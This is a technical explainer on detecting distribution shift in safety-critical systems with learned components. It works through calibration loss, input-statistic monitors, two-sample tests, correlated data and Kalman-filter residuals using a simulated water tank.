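# Shift-detection indicators for safety-critical systems

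## When an uncertainty estimate stops being trustworthy

Shift detection means monitoring a running system for signs that its operating conditions differ from those in which engineers built and tested it. It matters most for safety-critical systems, such as aircraft and chemical plants, where a failure can injure people or do serious damage. Many of these systems now contain a learned component, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image or a model that predicts how a machine will respond to a command. The component can report its uncertainty with each output, and a controller can keep a wider safety margin when that uncertainty is high. But the uncertainty estimate is based on past data, so if conditions change, it can become wrong without looking any different.

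The plant is the physical system under control. An indicator is a number that software computes during operation. It tends to rise when conditions move outside the range the model suits. A monitor is an indicator plus a rule for when to raise an alarm. After an alarm, operators may refit the model on recent data or switch to a fallback controller, which is a simpler controller that keeps the plant safe without the suspect component.

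### What calibration means

An uncertainty estimate is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model's 90% prediction intervals are calibrated, about nine in ten true values fall inside them, and that share is called the coverage. Engineers usually choose the interval width that would have contained 90% of the true values in a calibration set, which is data with known outcomes kept out of training. That width is right for later data only to the extent that they resemble the calibration set. For conformal prediction, a family of methods that come with a proof of coverage, the exact condition is that calibration and operating samples are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint probability distribution.

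When the condition fails, intervals labeled 90% no longer cover 90% of the true values. *SteelAgent* (Volkov, Sultimov et al., 2026) compared several ways of splitting data on the tensile strength of steel. With a random split, which could put related steels on both sides of the split, nominal 90% intervals covered 91.0% of the test values. Coverage fell to 83.1% when the test set held only unseen grades of steel, to 76.1% for unseen families of grades, and to 37.6% for unseen data sources. The mean width hardly differed, at 378 megapascals for the random split and 412 for unseen sources, so someone watching only the intervals would not have noticed the drop in coverage.

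An uncertainty estimate can be untrustworthy even before deployment if its calibration data is too similar to the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared two ways of calibrating intervals for the remaining life of turbofan engines. Calibrating on whole engines that the model had never seen gave sound coverage. Calibrating on held-back rows from engines that were also in the training set lowered coverage on new engines by 2 to 6 percentage points, because the model's errors were smaller on engines it had partly seen than on new ones.

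A change in the inputs does not always reduce coverage, though, and can even raise it. Volkov and colleagues point out that if a model errs by exactly one unit everywhere, an interval of plus or minus one unit will contain the true value however the inputs change. In a simulation in *Bayes with No Shame* (2026), the noise in the outcome doubles as the input goes from 0 to 1. A 90% interval calibrated on evenly spread inputs has a half-width of 2.51. The same interval covered 94.6% of outcomes when the test inputs clustered near 0, where the noise is lowest, but would cover only about 79% at the noisy end. Because coverage here is an average over inputs, a shift can raise or lower it, so detecting a change in the inputs does not establish that coverage has fallen.

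### The example tank

A simulated water tank is small enough to work all of this out by hand. Its base measures 1 square metre and it overflows at a level of 1.5 m. Water leaves through an outlet at 0.02 times the square root of the level, in cubic metres per second. A sensor samples the level every 10 s, so that, noise aside,

next level = level + 10 × (inflow − 0.02 × √level).

Inflow normally lies between 0.018 and 0.022 cubic metres per second. The level settles where outflow equals inflow, which puts it between about 0.8 and 1.2 m.

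Five small neural networks were trained to predict outflow from level over that range, and their mean prediction serves as the model. In normal operation, its one-step errors in predicted level are independent, with a standard deviation of 5 mm. If they are also Gaussian, the calibrated 90% interval is the predicted level plus or minus 8.2 mm. Meters record both inflow and outflow, but the model does not use the outflow readings.

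Four disturbances can strike the tank. The effects below assume that it starts at an inflow of 0.020 and a level of 1.0 m.

| Disturbance | What changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Inflow rise | Inflow goes up to 0.0236 | The level passes 1.2 m after about 80 s and settles near 1.39 m |
| Partial clog | Outflow falls by 2.5% at any given level | The measured level comes out about 5 mm above the prediction at each sample; the level settles near 1.05 m |
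| Meter drift | The outflow meter drifts by 3% | The reading is off by 0.0006; the water and the model's predictions stay as they were |
| Closed outlet | Outflow stops | The level rises 0.2 m per sample and the tank overflows after 25 s |

### Noise, missing data and kinds of shift

Some of a model's error is noise that more data would not remove, usually called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from knowing too little about the relation being modeled. The division between the two depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that is irreducible within a chosen class of models, and a richer class may make part of it predictable. If a pulsing pump caused some of the tank's 5 mm scatter, a model that tracked the pump could predict that part.

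*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample to the common textbook definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. In it, no amount of data from the usual regime reduces the uncertainty, but a single observation from elsewhere removes it. The tank's uncertainty is similar. A century of readings between 0.8 and 1.2 m would not settle what the networks should predict at 1.4 m, but a few readings at 1.4 m would mostly settle it. Calibration data from the normal range can therefore be used to estimate the noise, but they provide no direct evidence about errors outside that range.

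How badly this matters depends on what has shifted. Write x for the input and y for the outcome. In a covariate shift, as Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define it, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while the relation p(y|x) stays the same. Their example is a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. In a concept shift, p(y|x) changes. For a plant this means changed dynamics, such as a change in the friction of a car's tyres. (Usage varies. "Semantic shift" covers concept shift for Hodge and colleagues, while Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, use the term for familiar objects in unfamiliar form, like pedestrians in winter clothes.)

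For the tank's model, x is the level and y is the outflow. The inflow rise is a severe covariate shift because it raises the level past 1.2 m, outside the training support (the region where training data occur). The partial clog is a concept shift because it changes the relation between level and outflow. No reading looks unusual afterward, since 1.05 m is an ordinary level, but the 90% interval now covers only about 74% of measurements. The closed outlet changes the same relation much more. The meter drift is a sensor fault and causes no shift for a model that doesn't use the meter's readings.

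Lawal and colleagues measured how such differences affect coverage on seven engineering datasets, using eleven methods that always return an interval, with a nominal coverage of 95%. Where training and test inputs overlapped and the shift was mild, each method's mean coverage was between 81% and 94%. Some methods did worse in particular subgroups than their average suggested. A deep ensemble, which combines several networks, had 91% coverage overall but 81% in its worst subgroup. When the test inputs on five of the datasets were moved entirely beyond the training range, mean coverage fell to 46%. One of the worst results was for the heating loads of buildings. Methods based on decision trees predict a constant beyond the last value they trained on, and for buildings with more glazing than any in the training data, their intervals covered 2 to 4% of true loads.

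In two of the datasets, the inputs stayed familiar but their relation to the output changed. Mean coverage there was 0.81, a milder drop but one that is harder to anticipate. In one of these datasets, an air-quality sensor's readings moved from autumn into winter. No more than 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any single input, so a check on input ranges would have flagged very little, yet coverage dropped to between 0.71 and 0.92, depending on the method.

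### Three regions that overlap

An input can satisfy the specification and get a correct answer even if it resembles nothing in the training data. It is therefore useful to distinguish three regions: inputs that satisfy the specification, inputs that resemble the training data, and inputs the model answers correctly.

The operational design domain is the written specification of the conditions under which a system should work. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for one description of the whole system's conditions and a more detailed one, the operational design domain proper, for the learned component. It asks for both because system-level descriptions lack the detail that engineers need to select data and train a model. The training distribution is the population from which the training data came, and an out-of-distribution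 input is unlike the inputs drawn from it. The model scope is the set of inputs on which a given model is accurate enough, whether or not they resemble its training data.

The design domain, the training data and the model scope can cover different inputs. In an example from Hodge and colleagues, a Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a sign detector in a European car. A rare European sign is inside the domain but may have too few training images for the model to learn it. Another sign may have plenty of images but remain outside the model scope because the training procedure failed to fit it. Training data can also fall outside the design domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 64% of the training images for a runway detector were inside its design domain.

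Out-of-distribution monitoring assumes that the training distribution roughly coincides with the model scope, meaning the inputs the model gets right. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that this is a poor basis for judging a monitor. They brightened the test images for an image classifier by increasing factors, and accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at a factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. These figures don't show where the training distribution ends. A monitor that rejected everything at factor 2 would reject about four correct answers for each wrong one, and a monitor that accepted all the originals would accept the 6.3% that the classifier got wrong. The classifier's own confidence doesn't solve the problem, since neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence, as Ferreira and colleagues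 stress.

Suppose the tank's specification allows any level below the rim. A level of 1.39 m is then inside the design domain but outside the training distribution, and whether it is inside the model scope depends on how the five networks extrapolate. The clog shrinks the model scope without any change in the inputs. A level of 1.05 m is still inside both the design domain and the training range, but the model now overstates outflow there by about 2.5%, so the level is out of scope for any use that needs 2% accuracy. If the specification lists level and inflow but omits the state of the outlet, this is what EASA calls a "novelty", meaning data that the existing parameters place inside the domain but that a missing parameter would have excluded.

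### False alarms, misses and delay

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed, and a miss is a change that raises no alarm. Monitors run continuously, so a miss at one sample often just delays the alarm until a later one. The detection delay is the time between a change and the resulting alarm. The average run length is the expected number of samples until an alarm. Engineers state it separately for normal operation, where it should be long, and for operation after a change, where it should be short. *CHASM* (2026) writes these two values as ARL₀ and ARL₁.

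For a rule that judges each independent sample alone, the normal run length and the expected delay follow from simple probabilities. Suppose a monitor on the tank raises an alarm whenever a one-step error exceeds 15 mm, or three standard deviations, in either direction. Gaussian errors do this by chance in 0.27% of samples, which gives a normal run length of 1/0.0027, or about 370 samples, the standard figure in *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control. At one sample every 10 s, that is roughly one false alarm an hour. After the partial clog, the errors centre on 5 mm instead of zero. The chance of an alarm rises only to about 2.3% per sample, so the expected delay is about 44 samples, or just over seven minutes. Lowering the threshold to 10 mm cuts the delay to about six samples but raises a false alarm about every 22 samples, or less than four minutes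 apart. Much of the work in designing monitors goes into improving this trade-off.

Published figures for detection delay and average run length need careful reading. *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) defines expected delay only over runs with no false alarm before the change. Without that condition, an early false alarm would enter the average as a negative delay and make the monitor look faster than it is. Average run length is a mean, so it can hide early false alarms. A monitor with even odds of a false alarm at sample 1 or sample 739 also averages 370 samples, even though half of its runs have a false alarm at the first sample. For this reason, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any fixed time.

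### What the signals compare

Input statistics compare live inputs with the training data. For the tank, they show whether recent levels resemble those the networks trained on, which were between 0.8 and 1.2 m. A residual is the measured level minus the predicted one, and persistent residuals, a run on the same side of zero, suggest that the model no longer fits. Physics checks compare values with physical law. Because water is conserved, the change in level over 10 s, times the base area, has to match metered inflow minus metered outflow over the same 10 s. Ensemble disagreement compares models with one another, here the five networks' outflow predictions at the same level.

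The indicators also differ in how soon they are available. Input statistics and ensemble disagreement need only the current input, so they can raise an alarm before anyone knows whether the prediction was right. Residuals require the measured outcome, and so does a direct check of coverage, which counts how often measurements fall inside the stated intervals. The outcome is available after 10 s in the tank, but may require a laboratory test for a steel part.

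## Input statistics: comparing live inputs with the training data

The simplest input check compares each reading with limits that engineers set in advance. When the tank's inflow rises to 0.0236 cubic metres per second, the first reading exceeds the normal upper limit of 0.022. The level takes about 80 s to leave the training range, so the alarm comes well before the predictions become doubtful.

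### Limits on one quantity at a time

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, set limits of this kind for a camera system that detects people on an air taxi's landing site. A drone stood in for the taxi and mannequins for the people. The limits covered height above ground (20 to 50 m), speed (up to 10 m/s), camera tilt (up to 10° either way) and location. They reflect how the images change, since people cover fewer pixels from higher up, speed blurs them, and tilt changes their outline. Height above ground has to be calculated, because satellite navigation gives altitude relative to a smooth model of the Earth. The software looks up the terrain height on a map and subtracts it.

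The team made twelve flights, some deliberately outside the limits, and labelled 587 of the images by hand. Across all the labelled images, the network found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the limits, the figures were 87% and 96%. The limits clearly separated good conditions from bad ones, but the size of the gap depends on how far outside them the team chose to fly. One flight was at 80 m, and two had the camera tilted by 45°.

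Limits also catch some simple software faults. Hodge and colleagues mention a program that expects a temperature in Celsius but receives it in Fahrenheit, so 20 degrees would arrive as 68.

An image has no single reading to compare with a limit, so Torens and colleagues reduce each one to four numbers between 0 and 1:

- Brightness is the mean grey value divided by 255, the highest possible value.
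- Saturation is the mean strength of colour, also divided by 255.
- Entropy stands in for contrast. It is −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i), where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey value i, divided by its maximum of 8.
- The amount of edges is the share of pixels with a value of at least 25 after a Laplace filter, which turns abrupt changes in brightness into high values.

To set the limits, they compute four properties of every training image, fit a beta distribution (a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1) to each property's values, and cut off the tails, where training images are scarce. Dario and colleagues use the same four properties, with a 1% quantile as an example, and flag an image if any property falls outside its interval. If each interval leaves out 1% of ordinary images, the four together flag up to 4% of them.

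For the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape on the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the amount of edges never exceeded 0.01, whereas on the other flights it never fell below 0.1. A limit on edges would therefore catch this fault easily, while limits on the other three measures would probably miss it. None of the four measures depends much on what the image shows. For example, an overturned truck, which Ferreira and colleagues describe as a familiar object in an unusual setting, can be as bright and have as many edges as an upright one.

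### Distance from the training data

Separate limits also miss unusual combinations. Suppose the inflow in the tank's training data averages 0.020 with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the level averages 1.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. Suppose also that the two have a correlation of 0.9, because a higher inflow eventually raises the level. An inflow of 0.0215 and a level of 0.85 m are each ordinary, but they rarely occur together.

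The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account. For a vector of inputs x, with training mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its square is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For two inputs that lie a and b standard deviations from their means and have correlation ρ, this becomes (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²). The odd pair above has a = 1.5 and b = −1.5, which gives D² = 45. An inflow of 0.0215 with a level of 1.15 m, where both deviations have the same sign, gives 2.4. If the data are Gaussian, D² for two inputs exceeds 9.2 in 1% of normal samples, so 9.2 is a natural threshold.

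Real data are seldom Gaussian, so engineers usually set the threshold from the scores of normal data kept out of training. A 99% quantile gives a false alarm about every 100 samples, or every 17 minutes on the tank. Reducing that to one a day requires a threshold that only one normal sample in 8,640 exceeds. Estimating it takes many days of normal data, or a fitted curve whose tail is largely an assumption. Torens and colleagues, who apply the Mahalanobis distance to their four image properties, have to trade accuracy against availability, because a stricter cut-off leaves fewer images on which the detector can be used.

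The Mahalanobis distance treats the training data as one elliptical cloud. If a plant runs at either half load or full load, the mean lies between the two, at a load where the plant never runs, and yet an input there scores zero. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids this. It is

dₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest training input, after scaling so that no input dominates because of its units. The threshold again comes from held-out data, because each training input is at distance zero from itself. The price is that the monitor has to store the training data, or a sample of them, and search them at every step.

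With hundreds of correlated sensors, Σ is close to singular and its inverse becomes unreliable. Process monitoring in industrial plants therefore often starts with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which the standardized inputs z vary most. Let P hold the leading directions as columns, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and let t = Pᵀz be the position along them. Two statistics then divide the work:

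- Hotelling's T² = Σ tᵢ²/λᵢ measures how far the inputs have moved along the usual directions.
- The squared prediction error, SPE = ‖z − Pt‖², measures how far they have moved away from those directions.

One direction, in which inflow and level rise together, is enough for the tank's two inputs. The variance along it is 1.9, and the remaining variance is 0.1. With Gaussian thresholds at the 1% level, the disturbances score as follows.

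| Situation | Inflow | Level | T² (alarm above 6.6) | SPE (alarm above 0.66) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow rise, first reading | 0.0236 | 1.00 m | 3.4 | 6.5 (alarm) |
| Inflow rise, settled | 0.0236 | 1.39 m | 14.8 (alarm) | 0.05 |
| Partial clog, settled | 0.020 | 1.05 m | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Closed outlet, after 10 s | 0.020 | 1.20 m | 1.1 | 2.0 (alarm) |

At first, the rise in inflow breaks the usual relationship between inflow and level, which raises the SPE. Once the level has caught up, the relationship holds again, but both values are far outside their usual ranges, so only T² is high. A monitor that used only one of these statistics would miss the disturbance for part of its duration.

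An autoencoder extends the same idea to curved patterns. An encoder network φ compresses the input into a few numbers, and a decoder network ψ rebuilds the input from them. Training on normal data makes the reconstruction error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² small for familiar inputs, and the monitor raises an alarm when the error exceeds a quantile of its values on held-out data. However, low error on familiar inputs doesn't guarantee high error on unfamiliar ones, so some designs also check whether the compressed numbers are unusual. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025), a survey, describes one such autoencoder and concludes that input monitors work for obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions.

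Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, point out that pixel-by-pixel distance between images has little to do with a change in what they show. Designers therefore usually compute the distance on a compressed representation, often one taken from the monitored network. But the network may have discarded whatever was irrelevant to its original task, which can include the feature that later changes.

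### Tests on a window of inputs

All the scores above are computed from one input at a time, so they react quickly but miss shifts in which each reading is normal on its own and only the mix of readings has changed. Two-sample tests check for such shifts by comparing a window of recent inputs with a reference set from normal operation.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test handles one input at a time. Its statistic is the largest gap, over all values z, between the share of reference values at or below z and the share of live values at or below z. With a window of n independent samples and a much larger reference set, a gap above about 1.36/√n occurs by chance 5% of the time. With K inputs, the Bonferroni correction keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% by testing each input at the 5%/K level. The correction is valid however the inputs depend on one another, but when there are many inputs,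 a shift is detected only if at least one of them shows a large gap.

A longer window can detect a smaller gap, but it also takes longer to fill with new data. When k samples from after the change have entered a window of n, the gap is on average only k/n of its final size. Leaving out random scatter, the threshold above gives these delays:

| Window length | Smallest detectable gap | Delay for a gap of 1 | Delay for a gap of 0.2 |
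|---|---|---|---|
| 25 samples | 0.27 | 7 samples | Usually missed |
| 100 samples | 0.14 | 14 samples | 68 samples |
| 400 samples | 0.07 | 28 samples | 136 samples |

A gap of 1 means that the old and new values don't overlap. A single range check would detect such a change faster than any of these windows.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all inputs jointly, so it can also pick up a change in their correlations. It uses a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs, such as k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), with σ set to the median distance between samples. The squared statistic is

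MMD² = mean similarity within the reference set + mean similarity within the window − 2 × mean similarity between the two.

If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel on average. A permutation test sets the threshold by pooling the two sets, splitting them again at random and recomputing the statistic, perhaps a thousand times. The monitor raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies Kolmogorov–Smirnov to a classifier's output scores and MMD to its internal representations, both on sliding windows. MMD can detect a shift in the representations even when the distribution of scores has not changed.

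A third approach trains a new classifier to tell reference inputs from live ones, using half of each set for training and half for testing. If the two sets come from the same distribution, accuracy on the test half should be close to 50%. A binomial test gives the threshold for detecting a shift. At the 5% level, the classifier must label at least 15 of 20 test samples correctly (75%), or 59 of 100. A short window therefore makes shifts harder to detect, because it leaves little data for training and raises the accuracy required. The inputs that the classifier most confidently labels as live also help engineers see what changed.

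### How often the tests succeed

The standard comparison of shift-detection methods is *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). They simulated shifts in two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Some shifts added noise, others rotated and zoomed the images or removed part of one class, and most affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran each test at the 5% significance level on 10 to 10,000 shifted samples and repeated it over five random splits. The table gives the share of shifts that four of the methods detected.

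| Method | 10 samples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov on the image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on the output of an untrained encoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Surprisingly, many separate tests with the Bonferroni correction did about as well as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The size of the shift affected detection more than the choice of method. The best method detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones with 100 samples, and 54% of small ones with 10,000 samples.

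Later studies confirm the need for large samples and show that the ranking of tests depends on the data. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) compared methods on *Blob*, a standard two-sample test problem. With 90 samples from each distribution, every method detected the difference less than 21% of the time. Classifier-based tests, which set aside half their data for training, performed worse than the kernel tests that adapt to the data. *ASK-NN* (2026) compared tests on high-dimensional Gaussian data and found that MMD was among the two best when the mean shifted. The ranking changed substantially when the variance shifted, with a new nearest-neighbour test performing best and an older one losing almost all its power.

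In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) first reproduced detection rates from *Failing Loudly* to within 0.03 to 0.05 on average, then used a table of 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol. They injected four types of drift and ran five tests on eleven columns. For stronger drift, a fast approximation of MMD detected 80.4% of the drifted portions, with false alarms on 3.2% of the others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, run column by column, raised an alarm on every portion, drifted or not, because some columns work like identification numbers and differed between the reference set and each portion even when nothing else had changed. A running-hours counter on a machine would have the same effect, so engineers need to remove such columns before testing. When the injected drift altered fewer than 0.6% of rows, neither of the two better tests reliably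 distinguished drifted data from the rest. These figures don't apply directly to pure input monitoring, because one of the eleven columns was an artificial outcome.

On the tank, collecting a hundred samples takes 17 minutes, but a closed outlet causes an overflow in 25 s. Window tests are therefore useful for slow changes, and limits or distance scores have to cover the fast ones.

### Changes in the relation between input and outcome

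Cobb and Van Looveren note that a change only in p(y|x) is undetectable in principle without outcomes. The input distribution stays the same, so no test on the inputs can have any power to detect the change, however long the window.

The partial clog comes close to this case. The networks' only input is the level, which settles at 1.05 m instead of 1.00 m. An inflow of 0.0205, well inside the normal range, would have the same effect. A test on the level alone cannot distinguish the two, even though the networks overstate the outflow during the clog and remain accurate at the higher inflow. The meter drift doesn't change the input, so the test correctly raises no alarm.

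In a plant, unlike in an image classifier, the outcome of one step becomes an input to the next, so changed dynamics eventually affect the inputs. This is why the closed outlet raised the SPE after only 10 s, one sample before the level went above 1.2 m. A window test on inflow and level together might even reveal the clog in time, because the pair carries information about outflow. Comparing predicted with measured levels uses that information more directly, though.

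### Harmless shifts and the case for precaution

Input monitors also raise alarms when the model is working well. If the tank's inflow steps from 0.0185 to 0.0215, both ordinary values, the level takes a few minutes to follow. During that time, the Mahalanobis distance is far above its threshold. The networks use only the level, which never leaves its usual range, so their predictions are unaffected.

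Rabanser and colleagues also found shifts that did not reduce accuracy. Their tests detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test sets, which should come from one distribution. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but this made no difference to the classifier. In another dataset, photographs of objects from new angles were easy to tell from the old ones, and again accuracy did not suffer.

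Alarms like these support Guérin and colleagues' argument against judging monitors by how well they recognize unfamiliar inputs. For 27 unfamiliar image sets and two network designs, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every image from the unfamiliar set and accepted every image from the familiar one. When the unfamiliar set contained new kinds of object, which the network always gets wrong, the detector still typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. With blurred or brightened images and with adversarial ones (altered deliberately to cause errors), it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct outputs. Because the detector was already perfect, better recognition of unfamiliar inputs could not have prevented these failures.

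They also compared six real monitors, which ranked differently on detecting unfamiliar inputs than on detecting errors, so someone who chose a monitor by the first ranking could end up with the wrong one. Training images that the network gets wrong are poor examples of safe inputs for fitting a monitor. Leaving them out raised the share of errors that one monitor detected from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

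*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) takes the criticism further, arguing that an image can look valid pixel by pixel and yield a confident output even though the network's internal representation lacks the features needed for a sound estimate. The paper therefore proposes monitoring those features directly.

The main counterargument is precaution. Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, accept that a monitor of unfamiliar inputs will reject some correct outputs, but they consider a high rejection rate tolerable for abnormal images because these are rare. The disturbance that makes an input unfamiliar can also distort the internal network signals that other monitors use to look for errors, while a limit on brightness works regardless of what the network does. And engineers usually have no measured accuracy to rely on outside the training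 data, so the possibility that the model might still be right is a weak basis for letting it land an aircraft.

The argument for precaution holds only where rejecting an output is safe and practical. An air taxi with a full battery can abort a landing and try again, but each false alarm may put one that is nearly out of power in more danger. Precaution also doesn't prevent errors on familiar inputs, which is the more serious part of Guérin and colleagues' objection. An input monitor can be worth having as one safeguard among several, but the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the model is right.

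Some alarms about harmless shifts are avoidable. Cobb and Van Looveren describe tests that report only shifts that a chosen context variable cannot explain. For example, a skin-lesion classifier trained on patients of all ages might receive images of mostly older patients in the morning. With age as the context variable, the test would not flag that pattern but would still flag a faulty camera. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the inputs that look least like the training data and checking the model on those. In their experiments, this required far fewer labels than labeling the full sample would, but someone has to be available to supply them.

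### Readings that depend on one another

The thresholds for window tests assume independent samples, but samples from a control loop are correlated. In the tank, a deviation of the level from its settled value shrinks by only about 10% per sample, so successive levels would have a correlation of 0.9 even if the inflow varied at random from one sample to the next. For estimating a mean, n such readings are equivalent to n × (1 − 0.9)/(1 + 0.9), or n/19, independent ones, so a window of 100 levels is equivalent to about five. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a threshold set for 100 independent samples would raise an alarm in most windows with nothing wrong. With a corrected threshold, the test would need around two hours of data to detect the clog's small shift in level, and the inflow can easily drift enough in that time to produce the same shift.

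*A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) shows in simulation that autocorrelated noise can make its unadjusted detector raise alarms all the time, which makes it useless for finding real changes. *A Kernel Two-sample Test for Dynamical Systems* (2020) adapts MMD to autocorrelated data. It defines a measure of how quickly a system's present state stops depending on its past. Engineers can estimate this measure from data and use it to work out how many samples the test needs.

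A separate problem is that repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm, even with independent samples. *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers* (2020) warns that a 5% false-alarm rate applies to only one window. Over 20 independent windows, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Overlapping windows make the rate harder to predict. When a window of 100 samples moves forward by one, 99 samples stay the same, so successive results are nearly identical. Cobb and Van Looveren found that the usual way of bounding the error at each step can then overstate the false-alarm rate by orders of magnitude. When this happens, the threshold is far too strict and the detector misses changes it could have caught.

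A sounder way to set the threshold is to replay long recordings of normal operation through the whole monitor and adjust the threshold until the average run length is acceptable. The recordings must stay in their original order, because shuffling them would remove the correlation that causes the problem. Conformal martingales accumulate evidence against exchangeability sample by sample and control false alarms over an unlimited run. However, they also require data that are exchangeable in normal operation.

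The 2024 study on sensor networks tried two corrections for correlated readings. The first estimates the long-run variance, which includes the effect of correlation, and raises the threshold to match. The second fits a model that predicts each reading from earlier ones and tests only the prediction errors. The two worked about equally well when correlation was mild, but the study recommends the second when correlation is strong, as it is on the tank.

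## Persistent residuals: comparing predictions with measurements

When a model predicts each reading from earlier ones, its prediction errors are free of most of the correlation that distorts tests on the inputs. The errors also reflect how the plant responded, so they can reveal a clog even when the level looks ordinary.

### Prediction errors and innovations

The one-step prediction error is the measured output minus the model's prediction for that sample. Suppose the tank is at 1.0 m with an inflow of 0.020 cubic metres per second. The networks predict an equal outflow, so the predicted next level is also 1.0 m. But the outlet is partly clogged, and only 0.0195 cubic metres per second flows out. Over 10 s the difference adds 0.005 cubic metres of water, which raises the level by 5 mm. The next prediction starts from the new measurement and is again 5 mm too low.

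Starting from the latest measurement works only if sensors measure everything the model needs, and do so accurately. Otherwise engineers use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a model's predictions with noisy measurements to estimate the plant's state. The filter keeps a state estimate x̂ and a covariance matrix P for the error in that estimate. It predicts the output as ŷ = Cx̂, where the matrix C relates state to output. The prediction error has its own name here, the innovation:

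ν = y − ŷ, with predicted covariance S = CPCᵀ + R,

where R is the covariance of the sensor noise. The filter corrects x̂ by adding Kν, with the gain K = PCᵀS⁻¹, and then uses the plant model to move x̂ and P forward to the next sample. Random disturbances to the plant, with covariance Q, make P grow in that step. The filter therefore supplies a yardstick with each error, since S is the scatter that the innovations should have if the model, Q and R are all correct.

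In *Input design for maximizing statistical detection of parametric faults*, Münster, Brøndt and colleagues (2026) derive how a small parameter change in a linear plant affects the innovations. The fault adds a term to the innovation that is proportional to the fault's size and depends on the gain and past inputs. The tank's predictions start from the measured level, which amounts to a gain of 1, so the clog adds 5 mm to each innovation. A gain of 0.5 would correct only half of each error at once, so the clog's mean effect would build up to about 9 mm within five samples.

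### Checking the innovations against their predicted size

The normalized innovation squared has the same form as the Mahalanobis distance, with the innovation in place of the inputs:

NIS = νᵀS⁻¹ν.

If the model is right and the noise is Gaussian, the normalized innovation squared has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, where m is the number of measured outputs, so its mean is m. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes that calculating it does not require the true state, unlike the corresponding check on the state estimate x̂, so the check can run during operation.

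For the tank, the NIS is (ν / 5 mm)². The clog raises its expected value from 1 to 2, a change too small to recognize from one sample. Summing over a window of N samples gives a chi-squared variable with Nm degrees of freedom. Over 20 samples on the tank, the sum should lie between 9.6 and 34.2 in 95% of windows. The clog raises the sum's expected value to 40, but about a third of windows recorded entirely after the clog would still have sums below 34.2.

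*Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains that a sum below the lower limit means the filter is underconfident, with predicted covariances that are too large for the actual errors.

Many filters discard innovations beyond some limit, called a gate, to protect the state estimate from stray readings. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) warns that the usual chi-squared comparison is invalid for the innovations that remain. With a gate at two standard deviations, the mean NIS on the tank would fall from 1 to 0.77 even without a fault. A gate can also remove the evidence of a fault. When the tank's outlet closes, the first innovation is 200 mm, or 40 standard deviations, so the filter would discard it as an outlier. A monitor on a gated filter must therefore also count the discarded readings.

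### Bias, excess scatter and correlation

Squaring a residual removes its sign, which is the most useful part for detecting the clog. The mean of 20 normal residuals on the tank has a standard deviation of 5/√20, or 1.1 mm, so a bias of 5 mm shifts the mean by 4.5 standard deviations. A two-sided test of the mean at the 5% level would detect the clog in 99% of full windows, compared with about two thirds for the sum of squares. The sum of squares works better when errors grow in both directions, because the mean then stays at zero.

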